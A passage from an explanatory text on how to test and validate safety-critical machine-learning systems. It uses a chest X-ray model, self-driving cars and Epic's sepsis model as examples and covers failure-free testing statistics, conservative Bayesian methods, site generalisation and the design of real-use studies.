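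Only about 300 of the 29,960 scans would show a dangerous finding, and only those scans provide evidence about misses. If the claim is instead that the system misses at most 1 dangerous finding in 100, the formula requires 299 scans with such findings, which an archive might supply immediately. But an archive search retrieves the collapsed lungs that doctors noticed, which are likely to be the easier ones to detect.

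The 95% means that a system with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the claim, because that chance also depends on how many bad systems developers submit. The test can also fail systems that meet the claim. A system that misses exactly 1 in 10,000 meets the claim but fails the test 95% of the time, and a system with one-tenth that miss rate still has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 29,960 scans.

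A miss need not end the assessment. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study of self-driving cars, give the formula for any number of failures. With one miss, the hospital needs enough scans that a system at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of making no more than one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

This gives about 47,400 scans, and allowing two misses raises it to about 63,000. The hospital should choose the number of permitted misses before it starts. If it plans to stop at 29,960 scans when there are no misses but continue to 47,400 when there is one, a system at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

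All these figures assume that nothing relevant changes for 30 weeks or more. The developer must not update the model, the hospital must not replace a scanner, and the mix of patients must stay the same through the winter. If something does change, a clean run supports an upper limit only on the average miss rate over the period. For example, a system might miss nothing for 20 weeks and then, after a scanner update, start to miss 3 dangerous findings in 10,000 scans. It has the same 5% chance of a clean run as a system that misses 1 in 10,000 throughout, so the hospital could approve it after its miss rate had risen to three times the claimed rate.

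### Rates too low to test

Thirty weeks is feasible, but halving the permitted failure rate doubles the time needed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the test time for flight software allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

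Developers normally repair the faults that tests reveal, so the two NASA engineers asked whether the trend of improvement could replace some of the testing. They fitted trends to six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and those that rarely cause failures appear last. Littlewood and Strigini show the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

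They also asked what a clean record implies about the future if the assessor knows nothing else. They treated every failure rate λ as equally plausible beforehand. After t₀ hours without failure, Bayes' rule turns this into the distribution t₀ × exp(−λt₀), and averaging the chance of surviving t more hours over it gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without a failure has an even chance of running for a thousand more without one. Similarly, after 30,000 scans without a failure, there is an even chance of another 30,000 without one and a 37% chance of a full year without one.

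Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is unrealistic, so they also consider an assessor with real beliefs. This assessor tests a system for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. In their example, the assessor must already have put that chance at about 46% before the test, because 1,000 hours of evidence barely affects a claim about a million.

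Developers can also try to reach very low failure rates by combining systems, such as having two X-ray models read every scan. If each misses 1 in 100 dangerous findings and their misses are independent, both miss only 1 in 10,000. But independence is doubtful, because some findings are hard for any model to detect. Suppose 2% of dangerous findings are so faint that each model misses half of them, independently of the other, and neither misses any others. Each model still misses 1 in 100 overall, but both miss 1 in 200, 50 times the rate if all their misses were independent.

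Evidence from ordinary software supports this doubt. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Such an experiment can disprove independence for mediocre programs but cannot establish it for excellent ones, whose shared failures would be too rare to observe. The assessor would therefore have to test the combined system for as long as a single program.

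Littlewood and Strigini (2011) review the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and stand by their basic message. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt had moved to whether the test set-up was realistic and judged the answers correctly. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor had needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million demands, while a proposed successor needed 1 in a billion. They also correct the common misreading that they had set a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They had said only that each kind of evidence has a limit, which depends on the system and the budget.

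Some engineers conclude that probabilities are useless for design faults and that developers should follow good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between practices still requires judging which leads to fewer accidents. They add that nobody had collected good evidence on this, even for formal proofs, where researchers could have counted how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Their reply is persuasive, because an assessor who refuses to state a probability still has to decide whether to approve the system. A probability calculation is useful to the assessor even if it shows little ground for confidence.

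### Deaths on the road

Driving shows how much the evidence needed depends on which failures the assessor counts. In 2013, US drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to support three different claims about each rate, all at 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
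|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than that of human drivers, if the cars have no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20%, if it is about the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it really is 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

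The first figure for deaths comes from the X-ray formula with p = 1.09/100,000,000. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that many miles, and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, demonstrating the difference would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving before release.

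Larger fleets can gather this evidence faster. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks. Waymo, the robotaxi company, had driven more than 20 million miles by 2020 and has driven far more since. But a developer can usually run a fleet as large as 10,000 cars only after release, when the public is exposed to the risk.

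Pooling also hides differences between places. Suppose 100 hospitals use the X-ray system. It misses nothing at 99 of them, but at the last it makes a dangerous miss on 1 scan in 200. The pooled rate is 1 in 20,000, well within the claim, even though the last hospital has five dangerous misses a week.

Given the figures in the table, a developer may choose to demonstrate only a low crash rate. That is a reasonable start, because a few million miles can show whether a car crashes more often than human drivers do. But inferring the death rate from the crash rate requires assuming that the same share of crashes is fatal as with human drivers. This would be false for a car that avoids minor bumps but sometimes fails to see a pedestrian when driving fast, and without a theory of the car's failures, nobody can rule that out in advance.

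### Conservative Bayesian inference

Counting alone ignores everything else an assessor knows. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but the usual form requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of failure rates before the test. Few assessors can justify one, and when the test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the few beliefs that the assessor can defend. Its result is the lowest confidence that any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs would give.

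Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. The assessor states a confidence c, held before the test, that the failure rate is at most e, a target stricter than the required rate p. The worst prior that fits this belief has only two possible rates. It gives probability c to a rate of exactly e, the highest that still meets the target, because such a system is the least likely of the good ones to produce a clean run. It gives the remaining 1 − c to a rate just above p, because a system that barely breaks the claim is the hardest of the bad ones to expose. After n demands without failure, Bayes' rule gives the lowest possible confidence that the rate is at most p:

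c(1 − e)ⁿ / [c(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For the X-ray system, let e be 1/100,000 and p be 1/10,000. If c is 0.5, the confidence reaches 71% after 10,000 clean scans and 95% after about 32,700. Reaching 95% takes about 8,300 clean scans, or just over eight weeks, if c is 0.9, and about 57,100 if c is 0.1. The result is the probability that the system meets the claim, given the assessor's beliefs. Most people wrongly interpret the counting method's 95% this way.

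The method can therefore require either more or less testing than simple counting does. In Zhao and colleagues' main example, the assessor's target is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident that the cars meet this target needs 69 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

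The formula's result depends heavily on the prior. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence that the system meets the stricter target rate needs no testing, because a system that meets that rate also meets the looser one. No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim of a rate below e, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates that low.

The saving can also vanish after one failure. To handle failures, the assessor must add a lower limit on the failure rate, which is the best rate any such system could achieve. Suppose this limit is one dangerous miss in a million scans and c is 0.9. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula for this case, one miss raises the requirement from about 8,300 scans to about 54,000, which is more than the 47,400 that simple counting requires. The worst prior has changed, because a miss reduces confidence most when the good systems are assumed to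 be nearly perfect. For the same reason, Zhao and colleagues warn against reusing a worst prior for a different question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound does not give the highest expected number of failures, so an assessor who confuses the two will be too optimistic.

### What could justify the prior confidence

The difference between 8,300 and 32,700 scans depends entirely on whether c is 0.9 or 0.5. Scorzato's problem of choosing among rival models without a theory remains, because the assessor now has to choose c. A bridge engineer can justify high confidence from mechanics and can also make the beams stronger than necessary. Littlewood and Strigini note that software usually has neither a well-understood theory of its behaviour nor an identifiable kind of stress against which to add a margin.

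Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a part of the system that people do understand. A self-driving car may have a separate safety monitor that only brings the car to a safe stop. If developers build the monitor without machine learning, they can verify it by conventional methods, and c then expresses confidence in the monitor, whatever the network does. This is the best available justification, but it has no obvious equivalent for the X-ray system, because a simple program that recognized every collapsed lung would make the network unnecessary.

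A track record of similar systems is another possible source. If a developer's last n systems all met their targets and the assessor started with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini give the expected chance that the next one will meet its target as (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give 0.9. But checking by counting that one earlier system missed no more than 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean scans, so checking all eight would take about 2.4 million. The assessor must also believe that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no accepted measure of similarity for software. With no earlier systems, the formula gives one half, but this only reflects the assumption of ignorance, so it is not evidence for c = 0.5.

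That leaves expert judgment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) recommends formal methods of eliciting it, which the US nuclear industry has used in its risk studies. Experts review the test results, the development process and experience with comparable systems, then state how surprised they would be by various outcomes. These methods make a judgment open to inspection and less prone to bias, but they do not reveal a correct value of c. An assessor should therefore repeat the calculation for every value that a reasonable expert might defend. If the experts for the X-ray system range from 0.5 to 0.9, the hospital should plan for 33 weeks of scans rather than eight. It should also exclude from n any scans that helped persuade the experts, because including them would count the same evidence twice.

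### Tests that are not independent

The formulas so far also assume that each scan is an independent test. Suppose the hospital scans each patient ten times, and the system either sees a patient's problem every time or misses it every time. Then 30,000 scans count as only 3,000 independent tests, and a run with no failures supports a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 1,000.

An assessor may also be unsure whether the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes this doubt in conservative Bayesian inference. Its model has two unknowns, the overall probability x that a run fails and the probability λ that a run fails if the previous run failed. The runs are independent if λ equals x, but if λ is larger, failures come in clusters with long failure-free stretches between them. The assessor states how likely such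 clustering is, and the method again finds the worst prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs.

They found that a longer clean run can lower an assessor's confidence. For the X-ray system, with c = 0.9 and a 1% prior probability that failures cluster, their theorem gives 95% confidence after about 10,100 clean scans, compared with 8,300 if clustering is ruled out. Confidence rises to about 98%, then falls to about 82% after 300,000 clean scans and 38% after 500,000. By that point, a good system with a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 should have missed about five dangerous findings, so a perfectly clean record more likely means that the test cases were unusually easy or that nobody noticed the misses.

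The hospital would need almost ten years to read 500,000 scans, so the late decline in confidence matters little to it. A prior probability of clustering of 5% instead of 1% would matter right away, because confidence would then peak at about 93%, so it would never reach 95% however long the test lasted. The hospital would do better to check the labels and the choice of test cases than to read more scans.

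These figures are worst cases, and they depend on the target e. Salako and Zhao show that the decline disappears if the assessor believes the software may contain no faults at all, since a perfect system would also produce an endless run without failures. That belief is plausible for a simple reactor shutdown program but not for a network that already misreads 5% of scans. Here too, each failure adds substantially to the testing required, and consecutive failures add more than isolated ones.

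### Logs that omit the type of failure

A hospital can follow all this advice and still record too little detail. If it logs each mistake only as "error", it cannot tell how many were dangerous misses. Salako and Muhammad show that missing detail also weakens claims about the total error rate, even if the assessor uses a conservative method.

One example is a monitor in a self-driving car that repeatedly decides whether to intervene. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, and the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the two error rates together are at most about 1 in 10 billion. The quality of the log has no effect on the result until the monitor makes an error, but can then matter a great deal. In one case, the first error comes after about 900 billion correct decisions. To regain 95% confidence, the assessor needs roughly 10 billion further correct decisions if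 the type of error is unknown, but about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many, if it is known.

Knowing what kind of error occurred can make an assessor less confident, because the assessor may be unable to rule out a good monitor that errs almost exclusively through false alarms. If the one logged error was a missed danger, such a monitor is a very unlikely explanation, and a bad monitor becomes a more likely one. In the extreme case, the assessor cannot rule out a good monitor that never misses a danger. A single recorded miss then reduces the lowest defensible confidence to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. An assessor who knows only that one error occurred would wrongly calculate that confidence recovers.

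The gap is so large because the error rates in the example are extremely low, and the permanent loss of confidence comes from extreme scepticism. An assessor can avoid that loss by showing that even the best comparable systems sometimes make each type of error. If the types of the observed errors are no longer known, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the result for every possible combination and using the lowest. Two unlabelled errors, for example, could be two false alarms, two misses, or one of each.

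It is easier to keep a good log from the start. For each decision, Salako and Muhammad would record the software version, the inputs and the operating conditions, then determine the correct answer by a rule that is fixed in advance and doesn't use the system's own score. For the X-ray system, this means storing the scan, the machine, the model version and every probability the system gave, so that radiologists can later decide which findings it missed. The calculations assume that the radiologists' judgments are correct.

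## Testing before release, and why the results may not carry over

An error-free test on 30,000 scans supports a claim only about similar scans. Before release, the test scans usually come from other hospitals or earlier years, so an assessor also has to judge how far the result applies where the system will be used.

Developers can test a model on a random held-out set, on cases from a later period, at other sites, under deliberate changes, and in a silent trial, where the model runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. These tests are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, although deliberate changes can expose faults that even a silent trial misses.

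### Held-out scans, later scans and other hospitals

A random held-out set is the weakest test, because its scans differ from the training scans only by chance. It shows whether the model has overfitted, but it may not show even that if the developer splits the archive by scan instead of by patient. One person's scans can then end up in both the training and test sets, and the network can do well by recognizing the person.

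Testing on data from a later period takes hardly any extra work. If the developer trains the X-ray system on scans up to the end of 2024 and tests it on scans from 2025, the test measures how accurate the system is after a year of new patients, replaced machines and changed habits. But it covers only the changes that happened in that year, and accuracy may keep changing long after release.

Testing at other sites, which medical researchers call external validation, changes the equipment, patients and record-keeping all at once. The number of sites can matter more than the number of scans. If the X-ray system meets its claim at five outside hospitals, chosen at random from those that might buy it, the formula for clean runs gives 95% confidence only that it falls short of the claim at no more than about 45% of all such hospitals. Getting that figure below 10% takes 29 hospitals, all meeting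 the claim, and extra scans from the first five cannot replace the other 24. In practice, hospitals volunteer for such studies, which weakens the inference further.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alex D'Amour and colleagues at Google measured how differently networks with equal test scores can behave. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many such networks, because the test score gives no reason to prefer one over another.

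*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers trained the same image classifier fifty times, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The fifty classifiers had practically the same accuracy on the standard test photographs of ImageNet, a large public collection. They were then tested on copies of the photographs that were pixelated, blurred or changed in contrast or brightness. On some of these tests, accuracy varied between classifiers by orders of magnitude more than it had on the standard test, and a classifier's result on one kind of damage was a poor guide to its result on another. Because the standard scores had barely differed, a spread many times larger need not mean a large loss of accuracy. But nobody could have told from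 the standard test which classifiers would do badly.

The pattern also appeared in medical models. Networks that detect eye disease from retinal photographs differed more in performance on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Networks that recognize skin conditions were equally accurate overall but differed in their accuracy on particular skin types. For models that predict kidney injury from hospital records, the training procedure did not determine how much they relied on the patient's physiology and how much on the way the hospital operated.

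Test results therefore apply only to the set of weights that was tested. If the developer retrains the X-ray system with the same code and the same scans, and the held-out error is again 5%, the assessor still doesn't know how the new model will behave on the hospital's portable machine.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a specific requirement that a good held-out score does not guarantee. An assessor can score the model separately for each group of cases, such as bedside scans or patients over 80, or on data with a known shift, such as scans from a new machine. The assessor can also change one thing in a scan and see whether the reading changes when it shouldn't. All of these tests depend on someone thinking of the right group or change beforehand.

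### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature is a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not a sign of the condition itself. D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 example from Winkler and colleagues. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with surgical ink before photographing it. Ink is therefore more common in pictures of skin cancer, and a network can learn to treat it as evidence of cancer.

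The X-ray system could learn something similar from the tubes that doctors insert to drain air from around a collapsed lung. Suppose that of 100 collapsed lungs in the test archive, 80 already have a tube beside them. The system finds 79 of these but only 12 of the 20 without a tube. Its overall detection rate is 91%, but the rate is only 60% for untreated patients, who most need the warning.

A model that uses this shortcut scores well on a random held-out set, because the tubes are in those scans too. Testing at another hospital may not reveal the shortcut either, since doctors there insert the same tubes. The assessor has to suspect the problem, then score the model separately on untreated patients or compare its readings of the same scan before and after the tube is edited out.

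### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had already installed. The model used data from Epic Systems' hospital record software to score each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, every 15 minutes. The researchers examined about 38,500 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

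Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63 among Michigan Medicine patients, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. (A coin toss would score 0.5.) At the hospital's chosen cutoff, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, doctors who responded only to a patient's first alert would evaluate 15 patients for each one who eventually had sepsis. If they responded to every alert and looked for sepsis in the next four hours, they would evaluate 109.

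Much of the gap in AUC came from the outcome label. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by the doctor's first response, such as an order for antibiotics. In effect, the model had learned to predict whether and when doctors would recognize sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of US health agencies and removed scores that came after doctors had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition, which was not the clinically meaningful one.

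The first version of the model also used antibiotic orders as an input. This resembles the chest-tube shortcut, because an order is good evidence of sepsis but also shows that a doctor already suspects an infection.

Epic replied that the study had ignored the tuning that hospitals must do before using the model, that the cutoff was a low one suited to teams that want to flag more possible cases, and that customers could see the full formula. It also said the model had helped save thousands of lives. The point about tuning is fair, but it means that the documented accuracy does not automatically carry over to a new hospital. The choice of cutoff cannot explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all cutoffs, and a higher cutoff would have reduced the false alerts without catching any more of the missed cases. The first version of the model was a kind of logistic regression, a simple type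 of model whose assumptions Scorzato considers easy to state, but hospitals could not learn from reading the formula how accurate it would be on their own patients.

Researchers later compared the model's performance at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model was less accurate at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people.

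Epic released a second version in 2022. It is a more complex model that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first. It did better than the first version at every site. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 in the same study, and the second version's from 0.82 to 0.92. The sites still differed a great deal:

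| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Cutoff that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital cannot safely use another hospital's cutoff. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The table also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour of care if no blood count was available, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If the model gives no usable warning for these patients, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of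 all sepsis cases there.

### Silent trials

The four health systems in that study were already showing the alerts to staff. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the model could have helped to produce the outcomes it was credited with predicting. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the hospitals adopted the new version, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the hospitals had used the first version before, so it may already have been affecting those rates.

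A silent trial avoids this problem. The model runs on real inputs as they arrive, with some late or missing, and cannot affect anyone's care. Such a trial can expose an outdated threshold, as the London trial of Google's mammogram system did. But it would still have to last about 30 weeks to test the claim about the X-ray system's dangerous misses.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023 at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. They then ran it silently on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024. The AUC for the same model on the same encounters was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used in training, 0.94 under one based on US hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under one designed for public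 health surveillance.

Even 0.89 overstates how well the model would perform for a doctor on a ward. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and a model can easily rank most of them below the seriously ill. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, which often means the doctor suspects sepsis.

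Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that the unit of analysis had a larger effect. They ran the second version silently, without local tuning, during 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Counting each stay once gave an AUC of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked hour by hour how well the scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the false alerts rose to 24 for every true one.

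The first method favours the model in two ways. For a patient who develops sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so false alarms earlier in the stay do not count. For everyone else it uses the highest score of the whole stay, but half of those stays lasted less than five hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. The hourly AUC fell to 0.53, close to guessing, in a simulation of the common hospital practice of muting alerts for eight hours after each one. Other researchers have reported higher figures for individual predictions, including 0.84 in Dutta and colleagues' trial, though local training or differences in the calculation may explain this. A hospital should ask for results that reflect how its staff will receive alerts.

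A silent trial cannot show what doctors will do with the output, because it is hidden from them. Once they can see it, they may ignore correct warnings or trust wrong ones.

### When familiar and shifted accuracy rise together

Some evidence suggests that ordinary test scores are more useful than these cases imply. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are often more accurate on shifted data too, and when the two accuracies are plotted for many models, the points fall close to a straight line. Miller and colleagues named this pattern "accuracy on the line" in 2021. If models with 90% accuracy on familiar scans score 76% at a new hospital, and those with 95% score 82%, an assessor could predict that a model with 93% would score about 80% there.

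Someone must test other models on the same shift before anyone can draw that line. The line shows that better models remain better after the shift, but their accuracy can still fall. In the example, even the best model loses 13 percentage points.

For some tasks, there is no clear linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) found one for identifying animals in photographs from new camera traps and for classifying land use in later satellite images. They did not find one for detecting cancer in slides of lymph-node tissue from new hospitals, the task most like reading X-rays, and neither had Miller and colleagues. Accuracy on familiar data also predicted accuracy under a given shift better than accuracy under a different shift did. Passing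 a stress test on blurred scans is therefore limited evidence that a system will work on images from a new scanner.

The same study tested whether a model that scores well on one aspect of reliability tends to score well on others. It compared more than 500 models on five measures: accuracy on familiar data, the share of that accuracy kept when the data shifts, the share kept under adversarial attack, calibration, and the ability to flag inputs unlike the training data. For most pairs of measures, one score accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that funded the work, concludes that improving the measured scores might leave unmeasured qualities, such as performance in real use, unchanged.

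This finding is compatible with accuracy on the line because Corso and colleagues measured robustness as the ratio of a model's accuracy under a shift to its original accuracy. If one model falls from 80% to 64% and another from 90% to 72%, the second is still more accurate, but both have kept 80% of their original accuracy and so have the same robustness score. The researchers also removed the average differences between training methods before comparing scores, so the weak correlations apply to models built in similar ways.

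Some methods did improve several scores at once, notably starting from a network already trained on a large general collection of images. CSET's summary exaggerates when it says that almost all the other methods improved one score at a time. In the paper, training on slightly altered copies of the images improved every score except accuracy on familiar data, and combining several models improved every score except the flagging of unusual inputs.

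The study's overall "holistic reliability" score is an average of the five measures, so a model that scores 0 on one and 1 on the other four gets the same 0.8 as a model that scores 0.8 on each. The measures are helpful for comparing models and finding weaknesses, but none of them counts failures over a stated amount of use, so a hospital cannot turn them into a rate of dangerous misses.

### From a benchmark score to a claim about a hospital

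A benchmark is a standard data set and measure on which developers compare models. The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt a method from psychological testing to work out what a benchmark score can support. An IQ score is a fact about someone's answers to certain questions, and it takes further assumptions to get from there to a conclusion about intelligence. They treat a model's score in the same way and separate five inferences, each with its own conditions. For the X-ray system, these would be:

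| Inference | From the 5% test error to ... | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 5% on all scans of the same kind | The test scans are independent of the model, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | 5% on other hospitals' scans | Performance is stable across related tasks and data, and one measure of error is informative about others |
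| Conceptualization | Skill at reading chest X-rays in general | The test matches the real task, the scans represent every kind of finding, and the measure reflects good reading |
| Predictability | The claim that no system could do better | Developers have tried diverse models on enough data, and the inputs contain the relevant information |
| Decision | A rule such as "radiologists need not check scans that the system passes" | The rule reflects the benefits and harms, is fair across groups of patients, and has no bad effects on the wider service |

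An assessor using the method defines the intended conclusion, lists the conditions it depends on, collects evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The hospital needs the predictability inference only if the developer argues that the missed findings were impossible to see.

A developer can undermine generalization, which looks like the safest step, by using the test scans repeatedly. Suppose the developer tries 50 versions that all have a true error rate of 5%, tests each on the same 2,000 scans and reports the best result. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the best measured error rate would typically be about 3.9% by luck alone. Real versions tend to fail on the same scans, which reduces this bias, but an assessor can't judge its size without knowing how many versions the developer tried.

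The evidence for extrapolation is weaker. In an example from Freiesleben and Zezulka, researchers recreated ImageNet by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Existing models did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, although their ranking stayed the same. If years of repeated testing on the old set had caused the drop, newer models would be expected to lose more, but they lost less. The researchers therefore attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had collected the images. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better, but not about how often a model will be wrong on other images.

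That narrower conclusion is enough for tracking progress in a research field. It might also help a hospital choose between two products, although the lymph-node results do not show that rankings are equally stable in medicine. It does not help the hospital decide whether to use the better product at all, because both could miss more than 1 dangerous finding in 10,000 scans.

The test's conceptualization of the task also raises doubts. A radiologist compares a new scan with the patient's earlier ones and reads the doctor's notes, while the test may present each scan alone. The 5% figure also counts all kinds of error equally. On this evidence, the hospital could defend a conclusion such as "about 5% errors of all kinds on scans from the machines and patient groups in the test, with a radiologist still checking every scan". Any broader conclusion needs results from the hospital itself.

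### What a test report must state

A hospital that took no part in a test can judge whether the result applies to it only if the report states:

- the exact version of the model, and whether the developer has retrained it since
- what counted as a failure, at what cutoff, and whether the count was per scan, per patient or per alert
- the number of failures and the number of cases, with the statistical uncertainty
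- the sites, dates and machines, how the researchers chose them, and the result for each site as well as the average
- the mix of patients and findings, with error rates for each group, so that a hospital with more bedside scans can recalculate the total for itself
- how many cases the researchers excluded and why, including any for which the model gave no usable output
- who established the outcome labels and by what definition, and how much the result changes under another reasonable definition
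- how the developer kept the test cases separate from the training data, and how many versions it tried on them
- whether anyone tuned the model or its cutoff to the site before the test, and with how much local data
- whether staff could see the output during the test, and whether seeing it could have changed the labels
- which stress tests the developer ran, including those the model failed, and which foreseeable changes nobody tested

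## Designing a study of long-run performance in real use

Once the X-ray system is in use, the hospital can collect evidence about its own patients for years. Ordinary records are seldom good enough for this, so someone has to plan the study before the first scan.

### What the study needs

| Element | What the hospital would do | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Counted exposure | Log every scan the system reads, and count those with a dangerous finding separately | Ten misses could come from 10,000 scans or from a million |
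| Independent outcomes | Have radiologists who cannot see the system's output decide what each scan showed | The system's mistakes influence the labels, so it appears to be right |
| A fair comparator | Find out how often radiologists miss such findings without the system, in similar patients | Nobody knows whether five misses a year is better or worse than before |
| Complete reporting | Look for misses among the scans that the system passed as normal | The count includes only the misses that led to a complaint |
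| Logged versions | Store the model version with every reading | The average hides a bad update |
| An analysis fixed in advance | Write down the main outcome, the cutoff and the end date before starting | The analyst can pick the comparison that came out best |
| Long follow-up | Follow patients for long enough that a missed tumour would cause symptoms | A missed tumour counts as a correct reading because the patient still feels well |

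Complete reporting takes a lot of work when failures are rare. If the system misses five dangerous findings a year and radiologists recheck a random tenth of the scans it passed as normal, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that they find none of the five. Such an audit gives a good estimate of common errors, but to find dangerous misses the hospital should also search its records for patients later treated for a collapsed lung or another listed finding.

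Fixing the analysis in advance matters because a long study offers many possible comparisons. If the hospital compares the system with radiologists in ten separate groups of patients and there is no real difference in any of them, the usual 5% threshold gives about a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

The comparator is usually the hardest part of the study to obtain. Researchers can create one by running a randomised trial. Weather services can run two models on the same day, while a robotaxi company has to build a comparator from police records.

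### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

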